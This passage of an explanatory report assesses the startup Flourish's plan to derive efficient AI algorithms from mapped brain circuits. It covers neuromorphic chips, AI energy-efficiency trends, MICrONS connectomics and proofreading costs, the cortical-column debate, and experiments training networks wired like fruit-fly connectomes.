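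IBM's later NorthPole chip keeps memory next to computation, as the brain does, but doesn't use pulses. In 2023 IBM reported that NorthPole classified 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with comparable manufacturing technology. That is a bigger saving than Flourish's twelvefold target, but the design leaves each chip with only about 224 megabytes of memory. IBM used 16 chips for an LLM with three billion weights, and the 54 gigabytes of Qwen3.8-27B would fill more than 240.

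A result from 2026 follows the older approach. Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control* describes a chip modeled on the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. The chip ignores routine signals and responds to surprises. In simulated tests on heart recordings, it flagged irregular beats with 98% accuracy, twice as fast as conventional AI and with 10,000 times fewer calculations. The number of calculations doesn't measure energy use, because a chip also uses power for memory and for staying switched on. The task suits the method very well because most heartbeats are normal and the chip can ignore them.

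LLMs leave a chip much less work to skip. Every word of a prompt may affect the answer, and a standard model uses all its weights on every token. The usual training method also depends on tiny adjustments producing tiny changes in the output, which is awkward when a neuron either fires or doesn't. Programmers have spent many years writing AI software for GPUs, and a new chip has to be good enough to justify rewriting it. Batching removes much of the remaining incentive to switch, because a busy GPU already uses each fetch of its weights to serve many users.

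Some proposals aim at larger models. Stanford Bioengineering's *Kwabena Boahen Publishes Article on Synthetic Intelligence in Nature* summarizes one in which circuits imitate dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives signals, and respond to the order in which signals arrive. Boahen argues that such a system could run on watts in a smartphone instead of megawatts in the cloud, but his evidence is a computer model of a dendrite and a conceptual design for a device.

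Themis Prodromakis, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, works on memristors, components whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. A memristor can store a weight as a resistance and multiply by it when a voltage is applied, so the weight never has to move. Prodromakis says chips built this way could use up to 1,000 times less power. That figure is his hope for the technology and isn't comparable to IBM's measurements.

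Flourish could run into the same difficulties even though it works on algorithms. GPUs are built to process full grids of numbers, so they gain little when only a few scattered neurons in a network are active. A brain-like algorithm might need a brain-like chip to save much power, which could be one reason the company is talking to a chipmaker.

### Ordinary AI is getting more efficient too

While neuromorphic chips stayed in their niches, conventional chips became much more efficient. Hausfather, citing Epoch AI, writes that AI chips do about 150 times as much arithmetic per joule as in 2016 and that their efficiency doubles about every two years. Doubling every two years gives only a 32-fold gain in a decade. The rest probably comes from lower precision, as newer chips round numbers more coarsely and so do less work per calculation.

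Software has improved even faster. Elsworth and colleagues found that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Better models accounted for a factor of 23, and keeping machines busier for another factor of 1.4. The models compared were not the same, so part of the saving may come from sending prompts to smaller ones. The 33-fold reduction is still nearly three times the one Flourish is aiming for.

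A mixture-of-experts model resembles the brain in that it divides its network into parts and uses only a few for each token. Google's researchers credit this technique with reducing calculation and data movement by a factor of 10 to 100. Yang and Armour found that one such model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, scored slightly higher across seven benchmarks than Granite-4.2-30b while using 27 times less energy. Part of the gap arose because Granite reasoned at length before answering and Gemma did not. But a customer who switched from Granite to Gemma, which anyone can download, would save more than twice what Flourish promises.

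Oviedo and colleagues estimated in 2025 that improvements already in use somewhere, or nearly so, could cut the energy used per query by another factor of 8 to 20. Flourish's twelvefold target is near the middle of that range.

None of this has reduced AI's total electricity use. Yang and Armour found that turning on a model's reasoning mode raises its energy use about 3.7 times, and Ostrovsky reports that bigger models and growing demand have outweighed the savings. Plenty of buyers would want another twelvefold cut if it added to the ordinary gains rather than duplicating them.

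The longer Flourish takes, the less power it is likely to save compared with ordinary chips. If chip efficiency keeps doubling every two years, the work of a 600-watt chip in mid-2026 will take about 106 watts in mid-2031, when the company expects its breakthrough, and about 19 watts in 2036, around the end of its longer, ten-year schedule. An ordinary chip would then do today's work on the power of a brain, and Cortex AI would have to offer something besides low electricity costs. The trend could slow well before then, however.

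## Mapping brain circuits under the electron microscope

To find new algorithms in brain tissue, Flourish has to map which neurons in a piece of cortex connect to which, then work out what the circuit does. Other laboratories have become fairly good at the mapping. The US government program MICrONS tried to do both, for much the same reason as Flourish.

### Why synapses need electron microscopes

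A light microscope can't separate two objects that are too close together, however well its makers grind the lenses. The limit is roughly:

smallest separation = wavelength ÷ (2 × numerical aperture)

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For green light with a wavelength of 500 nanometers (billionths of a meter) and a very good lens with a numerical aperture of 1.4, the resolution limit is about 180 nanometers. The gap between two neurons at a synapse is about 20 nanometers wide. The thinnest axons, the fibers that carry a neuron's output, are less than 100 nanometers across.

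A light microscope works well for a biologist who wants to see only a few cells. In 1873 Camillo Golgi discovered a stain that colors a few neurons at random and leaves the rest clear, so each one stands out. But *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) explains that connectomics aims to show all the connections. When every fiber is visible under a light microscope, neighboring ones blur together. An electron microscope can tell them apart because electrons have wavelengths at least 10,000 times shorter than visible light.

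Connectomics laboratories use two kinds of electron microscope. A transmission microscope sends electrons through a very thin slice of tissue, while a scanning microscope collects electrons that scatter off a surface. With a scanning microscope, researchers can also image the top of a solid block of tissue, shave off a thin layer, and repeat.

### From a block of tissue to a list of connections

*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the MICrONS team mapped about a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex.

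Researchers first fix the tissue with chemicals that lock its parts in place. They stain it with a heavy metal such as osmium, which makes the cell membranes look dark under the microscope, and embed it in resin to make it hard enough to cut. Over 12 days, a machine cut the MICrONS block into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometers thick, and laid them on a tape. People watched in shifts around the clock, ready to stop the machine, because losing several slices in a row would leave a gap in every fiber that ran through them.

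Over about six months, five automated transmission microscopes photographed the slices at a resolution of about 4 nanometers, producing two petabytes (two million gigabytes) of data. Software then joined some 95 million images into whole slices and aligned the slices in a stack. Slices crack and fold during cutting, so the team trained neural networks to estimate how far each point in one slice had shifted relative to the next. Large folds were still the main cause of tracing errors.

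To trace the cells, another network estimated which neighboring points in the images belonged to the same cell, and a program joined the points into pieces and the pieces into cells. Other software marked the synapses and identified the sending and receiving cell at each one. In a sample the team checked by hand, the software had found 89% of the real synapses, and 96% of the synapses it marked were real.

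The software makes two kinds of mistake. It splits one neuron into several pieces, or it merges pieces of different neurons into one. On dendrites, it assigned 99% of inputs to the right cell. Axons are thinner and much harder to follow. The longest excitatory axon the team traced measured 18.9 millimeters, or about 470,000 steps of 40 nanometers. Software that made a splitting error only once in 10,000 steps would still break that axon into nearly 50 pieces. People therefore have to check and correct the results, which connectomics researchers call proofreading.

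The result is a table in which each row describes one synapse, with its position, the cell that sends the signal and the cell that receives it. The table for the larger part of the MICrONS volume has 337 million rows. One carefully checked neuron in it has 1,412 outgoing synapses. About three-quarters of them lead to an identifiable cell, and the rest end on loose fragments that nobody has yet attached to a neuron.

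### The cost of correcting errors

Proofreading limits how quickly and cheaply brain circuits can be mapped. By September 2024, people and programs had made more than a million corrections to the MICrONS map, but someone had checked the axons of only 1,433 neurons, less than 2% of the roughly 84,000 in the larger part of the volume. A full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 axon corrections a week, according to Bae and colleagues, and one axon needs between 100 and 1,000, so one neuron takes between a day and two weeks.

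A whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. Proofreading them at one day per neuron would take 280,000 person-years, assuming 250 working days a year. This is just below the range of 300,000 to 1 million person-years that *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) cites. The Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading it would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*.

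Those estimates may already be far too high. Google's PATHFINDER system, which traces neurons and checks whether their shapes are plausible, could make proofreading a mouse brain up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates assumed. An 84-fold speedup would reduce the work from 300,000 person-years to about 3,600, and its cost from $7 billion to $83 million, less than the cost of imaging. Google Research reports that another improvement, which cuts tracing errors by 4.4%, would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain. That also implies a total of about 3,600 person-years (157 divided by 0.044), so the company seems to be using the lower figure in its own planning.

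There are similar savings on fly brains. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program trained on past corrections and estimates that it could deliver 90% of the value of one kind of proofreading for 20% of the cost. But people still do much of the work. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, June 2026) called proofreading the "rate-limiting step", and *Probe-EM* (2026) put the effort for a single fly brain at tens of person-years.

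Flourish can study a cortical column without mapping a whole brain. Proofreading all 84,000 neurons in the larger part of the MICrONS volume would take 340 to 3,400 person-years at the old rate, but only 4 to 40 if PATHFINDER's best figure held for Flourish's tissue. A company with $500 million can afford 4 to 40 person-years of proofreading and could map several pieces of cortex to compare them, which no startup could have done ten years ago.

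### What MICrONS set out to do

The idea for Flourish came from MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), according to Catalio's George Petrocheilos. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which pays for research that might help US intelligence agencies, funded the program. It was a $100 million program, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*.

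Official documents confirm that Jacob Vogelstein ran MICrONS at the start. IARPA's call for proposals, *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS) Program* (2015), lists him as the contact, and he signed the announcement to researchers, *New funding opportunity*, as program manager. Johns Hopkins APL, a laboratory that helped test the program's results, says that both Vogelstein and David Markowitz oversaw the program. So Petrocheilos is right that Vogelstein led MICrONS, though he wasn't its only leader throughout.

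Vogelstein explained the program's aim to New in *5 Q's for Dr. Jacob Vogelstein, Program Manager at IARPA*. Machine learning at the time needed thousands or millions of examples, while people can often generalize from a few. He thought the missing knowledge lay at a scale neuroscientists could barely observe. Electrodes recorded from a handful of neurons and brain scanners averaged over millions, but the circuits that did the computing probably contained tens or hundreds of thousands. The program would start with a small pilot volume and then map a cubic millimeter, the supposed size of one such circuit. At the end of each of its three phases, it would test the teams' new algorithms on tasks such as recognizing an object despite changes in its appearance.

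### What the mouse map contains

The mapped tissue came from one male mouse and measured about 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 millimeters. It includes part of the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, and parts of three neighboring visual areas. Bae and colleagues counted more than 200,000 cells, including many that are not neurons, and about 524 million synapses.

Before killing the mouse, the researchers recorded the activity of about 76,000 neurons in its brain. The mouse carried a gene for a protein that glows when a neuron is active, and they imaged the glow with a microscope through a window in its skull. In each of 14 sessions over several days in March 2018, the mouse stood or ran on a treadmill while watching about 84 minutes of film clips, sports footage, computer-generated scenes and artificial patterns.

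The team then had to find the same neurons in the electron microscope images. They lined up the two sets of images using 2,934 landmarks, mostly cell bodies and branching blood vessels, with an average error of 3.8 micrometers. Experts matched about 15,400 neurons by hand. Two automatic methods gave the same match for about 29,600 neurons, and where experts had also matched the neuron, 89% of these matches were the same as theirs. In 1979 Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, gave an example of something it was no use asking for: the exact wiring of a cubic millimeter of brain and the firing of all its neurons. Bae and colleagues call their dataset a first draft of what Crick described.

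*Nature* published the map and several companion papers in April 2025. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports the finding most relevant to computation. Neurons that respond to similar images are more likely to connect to each other, even when they are in different layers or visual areas. Earlier experiments had found this "like-to-like" pattern in the primary visual cortex, but nobody knew how widely it held.

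Other researchers on the project studied inhibitory neurons, which make the cells they contact less likely to fire. The New York Times (2025) reported that some kinds connect only to certain types of neuron. Mariela Petkova, a Harvard biophysicist who was not on the project, told the newspaper, "The brain is a lot less messy than people thought." Wiring rules like these should make a circuit easier to copy, which is encouraging for Flourish.

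Researchers also used the recordings to train an AI model that they can keep experimenting on after the mouse's death. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* reports that the model learned to predict how neurons respond to video, and that it also made good predictions for kinds of images it had not seen in training, such as fields of moving dots. Researchers can show the model thousands of new images and then check how neurons with similar responses are wired. But the model reproduces the neurons' responses without using the mouse's circuit, so it doesn't explain how the circuit works.

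None of these findings is an algorithm that an engineer could put into an AI system. The like-to-like rule may not be new to engineers, because the same paper found that artificial networks trained on a simple classification task develop a similar pattern on their own.

MICrONS did produce some AI. IARPA's *MICrONS*, the program's official page, reports that an algorithm informed by neuroscience outperformed the state of the art in a proof of concept in mid-2019, and that the final algorithms handled noise in difficult images better. The 2019 result probably owed little to the detailed wiring, because it came little more than a year after the mouse's last recording and years before the team published the full map. Other researchers made progress on learning from few examples without brain maps. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could pick up some new tasks from a handful of examples in its prompt,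 mainly because its developers had used more text and computing power.

MICrONS had the same aim as Flourish and involved some of the same people. It succeeded as neuroscience but had little effect on AI. Flourish's supporters can argue that MICrONS spent most of its time building tools and collecting data, and that Flourish can start with both.

### Whether the cortex repeats one circuit

Much of Flourish's plan depends on the idea of the cortical column, which comes from Vernon Mountcastle, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins. In 1957 he published recordings from single neurons in the part of a cat's cortex that deals with touch. When he pushed an electrode straight down, the neurons along its path tended to respond to the same kind of stimulus, such as pressure on the skin or the movement of a joint. When he pushed it in at an angle, the kind of stimulus they responded to changed abruptly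 along the way. He concluded that neurons stacked vertically work together as a unit. In 1978 he proposed that all parts of the cortex carry out the same basic operation, and that some areas handle vision and others hearing because they have different connections.

Jeff Hawkins, who created the PalmPilot handheld computer and later co-founded the brain research company Numenta, built a theory of intelligence on this proposal. In his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argues that the human cortex has about 150,000 columns, that each column learns its own models of objects, and that the columns in effect vote on what a person is perceiving.

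There is good evidence that cortex is flexible. In 2000 Mriganka Sur's group at MIT described ferrets in which surgery soon after birth had redirected signals from the eyes to the hearing part of the brain. Neurons in the auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets could use them to see. This should not have worked if the two areas had started with entirely different circuits. The size of the human cortex is also easier to explain if evolution mostly added copies of something that already existed.

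Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams made the best-known case against the column in 2005, in an article subtitled "a structure without a function". They pointed out that neuroscientists use "column" for several different structures, which are present in some species, and even some individuals, but not others. Some squirrel monkeys have clear bands in their visual cortex that favor one eye or the other. Others have almost none, and nobody has found that they see any worse. Mice have a separate cluster of neurons for each large whisker, but some other whiskered animals lack these clusters. Since animals can do without these structures, they are unlikely to be the basic unit of thinking.

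This is a strong argument against columns as physical objects with edges, but a weaker one against Mountcastle's larger idea, because neurons could repeat the same pattern of connections throughout the cortex without forming visible bands or clusters.

But the pattern also varies. The number of neurons under a square millimeter of cortex differs about threefold among primate species. The fourth of the cortex's six layers is thick in visual areas but so thin in motor cortex that anatomists long thought it was missing there. The MICrONS researchers found that the mix of excitatory neurons differs even between neighboring visual areas.

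In September 2026, Liu (2026) reported in *最详细小鼠大脑运动皮层图谱绘成* on a new map of the mouse's motor cortex, which most earlier maps divided into two areas. Scientists in Switzerland and the US analyzed 547 experiments that traced where its neurons send their signals. They found 16 subareas, each with its own pattern of connections, but these subareas followed the same wiring logic in their links with the rest of the cortex. The result doesn't refute Mountcastle, who expected areas to differ in their outside connections, and it provides little information about the circuits inside each subarea.

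The evidence fits a common plan with many local changes better than it fits identical copies. Vogelstein's 2015 announcement relied on only part of Mountcastle's idea, the assumption that the brain uses the same kinds of computation at successive stages of processing within one sense, such as vision. Flourish could reasonably start from the same assumption, but it would have to map at least two or three different areas to learn which features of a column are part of the common plan and which are local.

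### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Even a perfect map of a column would lack information that an engineer needs to make it run. It wouldn't give the exact strength of each connection, though researchers can roughly estimate it from the images because bigger synapses tend to be stronger. A rough estimate may be good enough, since LLMs still work quite well after engineers round each weight to one of 16 values. But how readily a neuron fires also depends on its ion channels, the tiny pores that let electric charge through its membrane, and ordinary electron microscope images don't show which channels a neuron has.

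A harder problem is that the same circuit can behave in different ways. Chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin spread through brain tissue and change how strongly neurons respond, often without changing any wiring visible under a microscope. Eve Marder's laboratory at Brandeis University has shown that a group of about 30 neurons that controls a crab's stomach produces different rhythms in response to different chemicals, though the connections between the neurons stay the same.

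Neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons release, add to the difficulty. The brain has no dedicated way of clearing them quickly, so their effects can last much longer than those of an ordinary signal. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that a young zebrafish has more than 100 kinds of neuropeptide and that nobody yet understands how much they contribute to how the brain processes information.

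The most serious gap for Flourish is that a connectome does not show how the brain learns. It is a snapshot of a dead brain, with the results of everything the animal learned but not the rules by which its synapses grew stronger or weaker. Similarly, someone with only an LLM's weights could not tell how its developers trained it. Flourish wants a model that keeps learning, so it needs those rules more than the finished connections of one mouse.

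Other kinds of microscope may provide some of the missing chemical information. In expansion microscopy, researchers swell the tissue until its synapses are large enough to see with a light microscope, and attach labels that identify particular molecules. E11 Bio (2024) says a related method it is developing will also remove most of the proofreading, though it has an interest in promoting the method. SiliconANGLE mentions only electron microscopes in Flourish's plans.

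### The worm, and what recordings add

The worm *C. elegans*, which is about a millimeter long and has 302 neurons, is the obvious test of how much a wiring diagram can explain. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues in Cambridge, England, published a map of its nervous system. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* reports that the work took 16 years, with researchers coloring in the cells by hand from one slice to the next. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the cost at $16,500 per neuron, or about $5 million in all.

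Forty years later, neuroscientists still can't derive the worm's behavior from its wiring. The map has helped them a great deal with particular questions, such as which neurons make the worm back away from a touch, and some computer models based on it reproduce specific behaviors. But Jain and Lichtman write that a "grand synthesis" of the worm's genes, wiring and behavior has been elusive. They attribute this to evolution, which accumulates small fixes that work but aren't easy to understand.

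In 2023 Andrew Leifer's group at Princeton tested the wiring more directly by using light to switch on the worm's neurons one at a time and recording which others responded. The responses differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because some neurons were signaling with chemicals released outside synapses. If a complete map of 302 neurons gives unreliable predictions, a partial map of 84,000 will not be enough on its own to explain how those neurons work.

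The worm may be an unusually bad case, however. Most of its neurons are one of a kind or one of a pair, so each can have its own peculiarities. A piece of cortex contains thousands of neurons of the same type, so researchers can look for rules that hold on average, as the MICrONS team did. The 1986 map also came without any recordings of neural activity, which modern projects can collect from the same animal they map. Researchers can use these recordings to estimate the connection strengths and other quantities that the map leaves out.

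This has worked on a small scale in fish. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model of about 3,000 neurons in the brainstem of a young zebrafish, part of a circuit that controls its eyes. The modelers took the connections from one fish and used earlier experiments to decide which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish.

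Cortex will be harder. The MICrONS recordings cover only excitatory neurons, and the protein's glow changes too slowly to show individual pulses. Zanichelli and colleagues also warn that recording a brain's activity is often not enough, because many different settings of a model can produce the same activity. To choose between them, researchers have to interfere with the circuit, for example by silencing some neurons to see what changes. Flourish can do such experiments in its own laboratory, but only while the animal is alive, so it has to plan them before it makes the map.

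One promising result on the rules of learning comes from the elephantnose fish, which finds its way by sensing electric fields. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a map of part of the fish's hindbrain. The circuit there learns to predict the signals that the fish's own electric pulses cause, so that the fish can ignore them. A team led from Columbia University combined the map with other data to build what Januszewski and Jain call the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. The team had a big advantage because earlier experiments had already established what this circuit learns and which signals it learns from, which nobody has yet done for a cortical column.

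## Turning a wiring diagram into a working AI model

An engineer can use a connectome without understanding how it works. The simplest way is to copy the animal's wiring into an artificial network and train the network with ordinary AI methods. Each neuron becomes a unit, and wherever one neuron has synapses onto another, the engineer adds a one-way link between their units. The links' strengths start out random, and training adjusts them much as it adjusts the weights of an LLM.

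Three papers from October 2026 tested AI models based on the fruit fly. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Joonghui Cho and two colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, copied the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, which together have 166,700 neurons. They cite the 139,255-neuron map of a female fly's brain but don't use it. The male fly has 25.6 million one-way links between neurons, fewer than one in a thousand of the almost 28 billion possible. A link stands for about five synapses on average, but the team recorded only whether each link existed.

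### How activity moves through the network

At each step, every unit mixes its old activity with the signals arriving from other units. In the KAIST network the rule is:

new activity = ½ × old activity + ½ × tanh(outside input + total signal from other units)

The signal from each unit is its activity multiplied by the strength of the link. A negative strength means the sender inhibits the receiver. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, which stops activity from growing without limit. The team also scales down the strengths of links into units with many incoming links, since those units would otherwise be stuck near the maximum.

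Suppose a network has three units, A, B and C. All start at zero, and A receives a constant outside input of 1. A links to B with a strength of 2 and to C with a strength of −1. B links to C with a strength of 3.

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.18 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.10 |

In step 2, A's signal reaches both B and C. C receives −1 × 0.38, and half the tanh of that is −0.18, which becomes C's activity. In step 3, C also receives B's signal, so its total input is (−1 × 0.57) + (3 × 0.32) = 0.39. Half the tanh of 0.39 is 0.19, and adding half of C's old activity (−0.09) gives a new activity of 0.10.

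If the right answer requires C to reach 0.3 by step 3, the training program will strengthen the links from A to B and from B to C, and weaken the negative link from A to C. It can't connect C back to A, because the wiring has no such link. The KAIST network works the same way, with 25.6 million strengths to adjust and 64 steps for each sum.

### Checking that the wiring matters

A high score alone wouldn't prove that the fly's wiring helped, because a network with 25.6 million adjustable strengths might learn a small task however its units are connected. So the researchers also trained scrambled copies of the network. To make one, a program picks two links at random, say from P to Q and from R to S, and swaps their ends, so that P now connects to S and R to Q. Every neuron keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing links, but with different partners. The KAIST team made five swaps per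 link, which left only about 0.6% of the original links in place.

A cruder control would also scramble how many links each neuron has. Some neurons in a real brain have far more links than others, and a random network without these hubs might do worse for that reason alone. The KAIST paper cites work by N. Dhiman on the fly's visual system, in which the real wiring seemed to beat random wiring. Most of the advantage disappeared once the random networks kept each neuron's number of links and all the networks started training from the same initial link strengths.

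### Adding numbers and describing touches

The KAIST team's first task covered all 5,151 sums of two whole numbers with a total of up to 100. The researchers trained the network on 3,584 of them and tested it on 792 others. They kept pairs such as 34 + 25 and 25 + 34 in the same set, so the network couldn't pass by remembering a sum in reverse. Some groups of neurons received the digits, and 101 other groups represented the answers from 0 to 100.

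Networks with the fly's wiring got 92.77% of the test sums right on average, compared with 67.93% for the scrambled copies. The four runs with the real wiring scored 97%, 96%, 99% and 79%, all above the eight scrambled runs, which scored between 64% and 72%. The scrambled networks had still learned a good deal about addition, since their wrong answers were off by only about 1.3 on average.

The second task used a 100-word vocabulary to describe touches on the fly's legs. The researchers activated some of the model's 2,837 leg sensors to represent, for example, strong pressure on the right middle leg followed by weak movement on the right front leg. In each test, they presented two events in both orders, with a description of each order. The network passed only if it gave both correct pairings of sequence and description a higher probability than both incorrect ones. Random guessing would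 pass one time in six. The fly's wiring scored 61.59%, and the scrambled copies scored 44.17%.

Those figures are averages over four choices of which neurons receive words and which produce them. The gap was 26 percentage points for the choice the team used while developing its method, and 12 to 16 points for the other three. The smaller gaps are probably a better guide, because researchers can unintentionally tune a method to suit one setup. For the choice used during development, the team also made 20 scrambled copies of the wiring. The best of them scored 59%, compared with 71% for the real wiring.

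The network did use the touch signals. When the researchers gave it the signals from a different test, its score on a smaller set fell from 61% to 19%, close to guessing. But what it learned was patchy, and it matched fast and slow touches to the right descriptions only 4% of the time.

It's hard to tell from this how the fly's wiring compares with good AI designs. The team trained one conventional network, in which every unit connects to every other, and it scored 8.72% on the language task. It had as many connection strengths as the fly network but only 5,058 units, so it was not a close match. An AI company would care most about a comparison with a transformer, the network design behind most LLMs, but the team didn't test one.

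The experiment also doesn't show which feature of the wiring helps. It may be the two-way connections. In the fly, about 30% of links have a partner running in the opposite direction, compared with only about 0.5% in the scrambled copies. If two-way links explain the wiring's advantage, engineers could add them to any network without using the connectome. Flourish hopes to find principles of this sort, and the KAIST team suggests testing for this one by scrambling the wiring while keeping the two-way links.

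Flourish co-founder Joshua Vogelstein has tried a stricter version of the idea. In *Biological processing units*, he and his co-authors used the connectome of a fly larva, which has about 3,000 neurons. They left the strengths of its connections untrained and trained only the layers that feed information in and read answers out. The network recognized about 98% of handwritten digits but only 58% of small color photographs in a standard ten-category test. The digit result is respectable, though much simpler AI models can also read digits.

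### When random wiring beats the fly

*Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2026) found that some random networks do better than the real one. The researchers used the wiring of the female fly's brain and fed it pictures through a simulated fly eye with about 8,000 light-sensing cells. Signals had three steps to travel through the brain, and the model took its answer from the average activity of the Kenyon cells, a group of neurons involved in learning. Unlike the KAIST team, these researchers kept the number of synapses on each link, and training could only reduce a link's effect or reverse its sign.

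The model had three tasks. The first was telling blue circles from yellow ones, and every network scored close to 100%. The second was telling circles from stars, with the training shapes in the left half of the picture and the test shapes in the right half. The fly's wiring scored 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. The third was judging whether a picture had more blue dots or more yellow ones, with the total area of each color kept equal. The fly's wiring scored 64% when one color had 1.5 times as many dots as the other, and 85% when it had five times as many. Real flies also find larger ratios easier.

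The researchers compared the fly with four kinds of scrambled network, which differed in how far they respected the distances between neurons.

| Network | What the researchers changed | Shape and number tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Gave each neuron new targets at any distance | Better than the fly |
| Connection-pruned | Did the same, then removed links until the total wire length matched the fly's | Better than the fly |
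| Synapse-bin | Moved synapses only between pairs of neurons about equally far apart | Worse than the fly |
| Neuron-bin | Kept the links but shuffled how many synapses each had | Worse than the fly |

On shapes, the unconstrained network scored 70%, six points more than the fly network. Correig-Fraga and colleagues conclude that evolution found an efficient compromise, since long nerve fibers use energy and are hard to grow. That is plausible, but their connection-pruned network beat the fly network while using no more wire in total, which weakens the argument. They also made only one network of each kind, so an unusually good or bad one could skew the comparison.

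Flourish doesn't need to keep wires short in software, because a program can join two units at opposite ends of a model as easily as two neighbors. An animal's brain may therefore contain many compromises that an AI model would be better off without, and a wiring diagram doesn't show which connections help the brain compute and which just save wire. Wire length does matter on a chip, so the fly's layout may be more useful to a chip designer than to a programmer.

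The two papers don't necessarily contradict each other. Long random connections carry signals across the brain quickly, which greatly helps a network with only three steps. The scrambled KAIST networks also had shorter routes from the sensors to the output, but they had many more steps, so speed probably mattered less. Unlike the unconstrained network, the KAIST controls also kept each neuron's number of incoming links.

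### Copying the design instead of the wiring

*From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (Li, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) takes a looser approach. Its model, FlyVision, borrows some features of the fly's visual system, but not its actual connections, and uses ordinary AI engineering for the rest. One channel responds to parts of the image that are brighter than their surroundings, and another to parts that are darker. The signals then pass through three stages, in which units can send activity back to one another and four groups of units influence each other.

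The researchers compared FlyVision with ResNet18, a widely used image model from 2015. Operations in the table are billions of calculations per image.

| Task | Accuracy, FlyVision / ResNet18 | Weights, FlyVision / ResNet18 | Operations, FlyVision / ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.34% / 99.22% | 80,608 / 11.2 million | not given |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 78.03% / 83.44% | 81,408 / 11.2 million | not given |
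| Photographs in 1,000 categories (ImageNet) | 66.25% / 69.25% | 3.7 million / 11.7 million | 14.8 / 3.6 |
| Chest X-rays | 92.60% / 91.56% | 1.3 million / 11.2 million | 1.3 / 3.6 |

On digits, FlyVision matched ResNet18, which has 139 times as many weights, to within 12 images out of 10,000. This is less impressive than it sounds, because digits are so easy that most of ResNet18's weights are hardly needed. LeNet, a design from the 1990s, scored 98.60% with about half as many weights as FlyVision.

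The ImageNet result is more informative. FlyVision needed about a third as many weights as ResNet18 but four times as many operations, because it uses the same weights repeatedly and keeps the image large for longer. The version for X-rays shrinks the image sooner and runs each stage only once, so it needed fewer operations than ResNet18. A model with few weights is useful on a device with little memory, but it won't necessarily run quickly or use little power.

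Li and colleagues also didn't train a scrambled version, or remove the fly-like features one at a time, so FlyVision's good results may be due more to sensible engineering than to the fly. No one needed a connectome to think of the model's separate channels for light and dark, which physiologists had described in frogs and cats by the 1950s.

### From a fly to a language model

The KAIST experiment is decent evidence that an animal's wiring can help a network learn a small task, but an LLM is very different. The KAIST network has about a thousandth as many weights as the 27-billion-weight model whose power use Luo and colleagues measured, and a vocabulary of 100 words. The team also trained a separate network for each task, while one LLM can add numbers, describe a touch and do many other tasks.

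An advantage at this size could easily disappear in a larger model. Built-in structure helps most when a network has few examples to learn from, and a bigger network with more data can often learn the same structure itself. None of the three papers tested how the benefit of the fly's wiring changes as the network or its training data grows.

They didn't measure electricity either, and a GPU might waste much of what the fly's sparse wiring ought to save.

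Flourish also wants to learn from mammals, but the same experiment would be hard to do well on cortex today. Most axons in the MICrONS map still need proofreading, so a network based on it would be missing a large share of its connections. The map also covers only part of the brain, so the network would lack signals from the rest, whereas a fly's brain is small enough to map whole.

### Whether AI still needs neuroscience

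AI took some of its basic ideas from the brain. The National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024) traces the influence back to the perceptron, a simple learning machine that psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. The perceptron added up weighted inputs and sent a signal if the total was high enough, like a very simplified neuron.

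AI's most successful borrowing from neuroscience came from research on vision. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons in a cat's visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles, each in its own small part of the scene. Other neurons respond to the same edge over a wider area. In 1980, the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers modeled on the two types. Yann LeCun and his colleagues developed the idea into the convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns all over an image. In 2012, one of these networks won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

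Hubel and Wiesel used electrodes to make a discovery about the cortex long before anyone could map a cubic millimeter of brain. Their discovery led to a very valuable kind of AI, but that took about 50 years. Much of the delay was a wait for faster computers and larger collections of images, and a company starting now has both. Even so, Flourish's five-year target would be very fast by comparison.

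Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), made the best-known argument against this kind of borrowing in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. Over 70 years of AI, he wrote, researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision repeatedly built their own knowledge of the problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but then progress stalled, and simpler methods that could use more computing power overtook them. He concluded that researchers should focus on general methods, such as search and learning, that keep improving as computers get cheaper.

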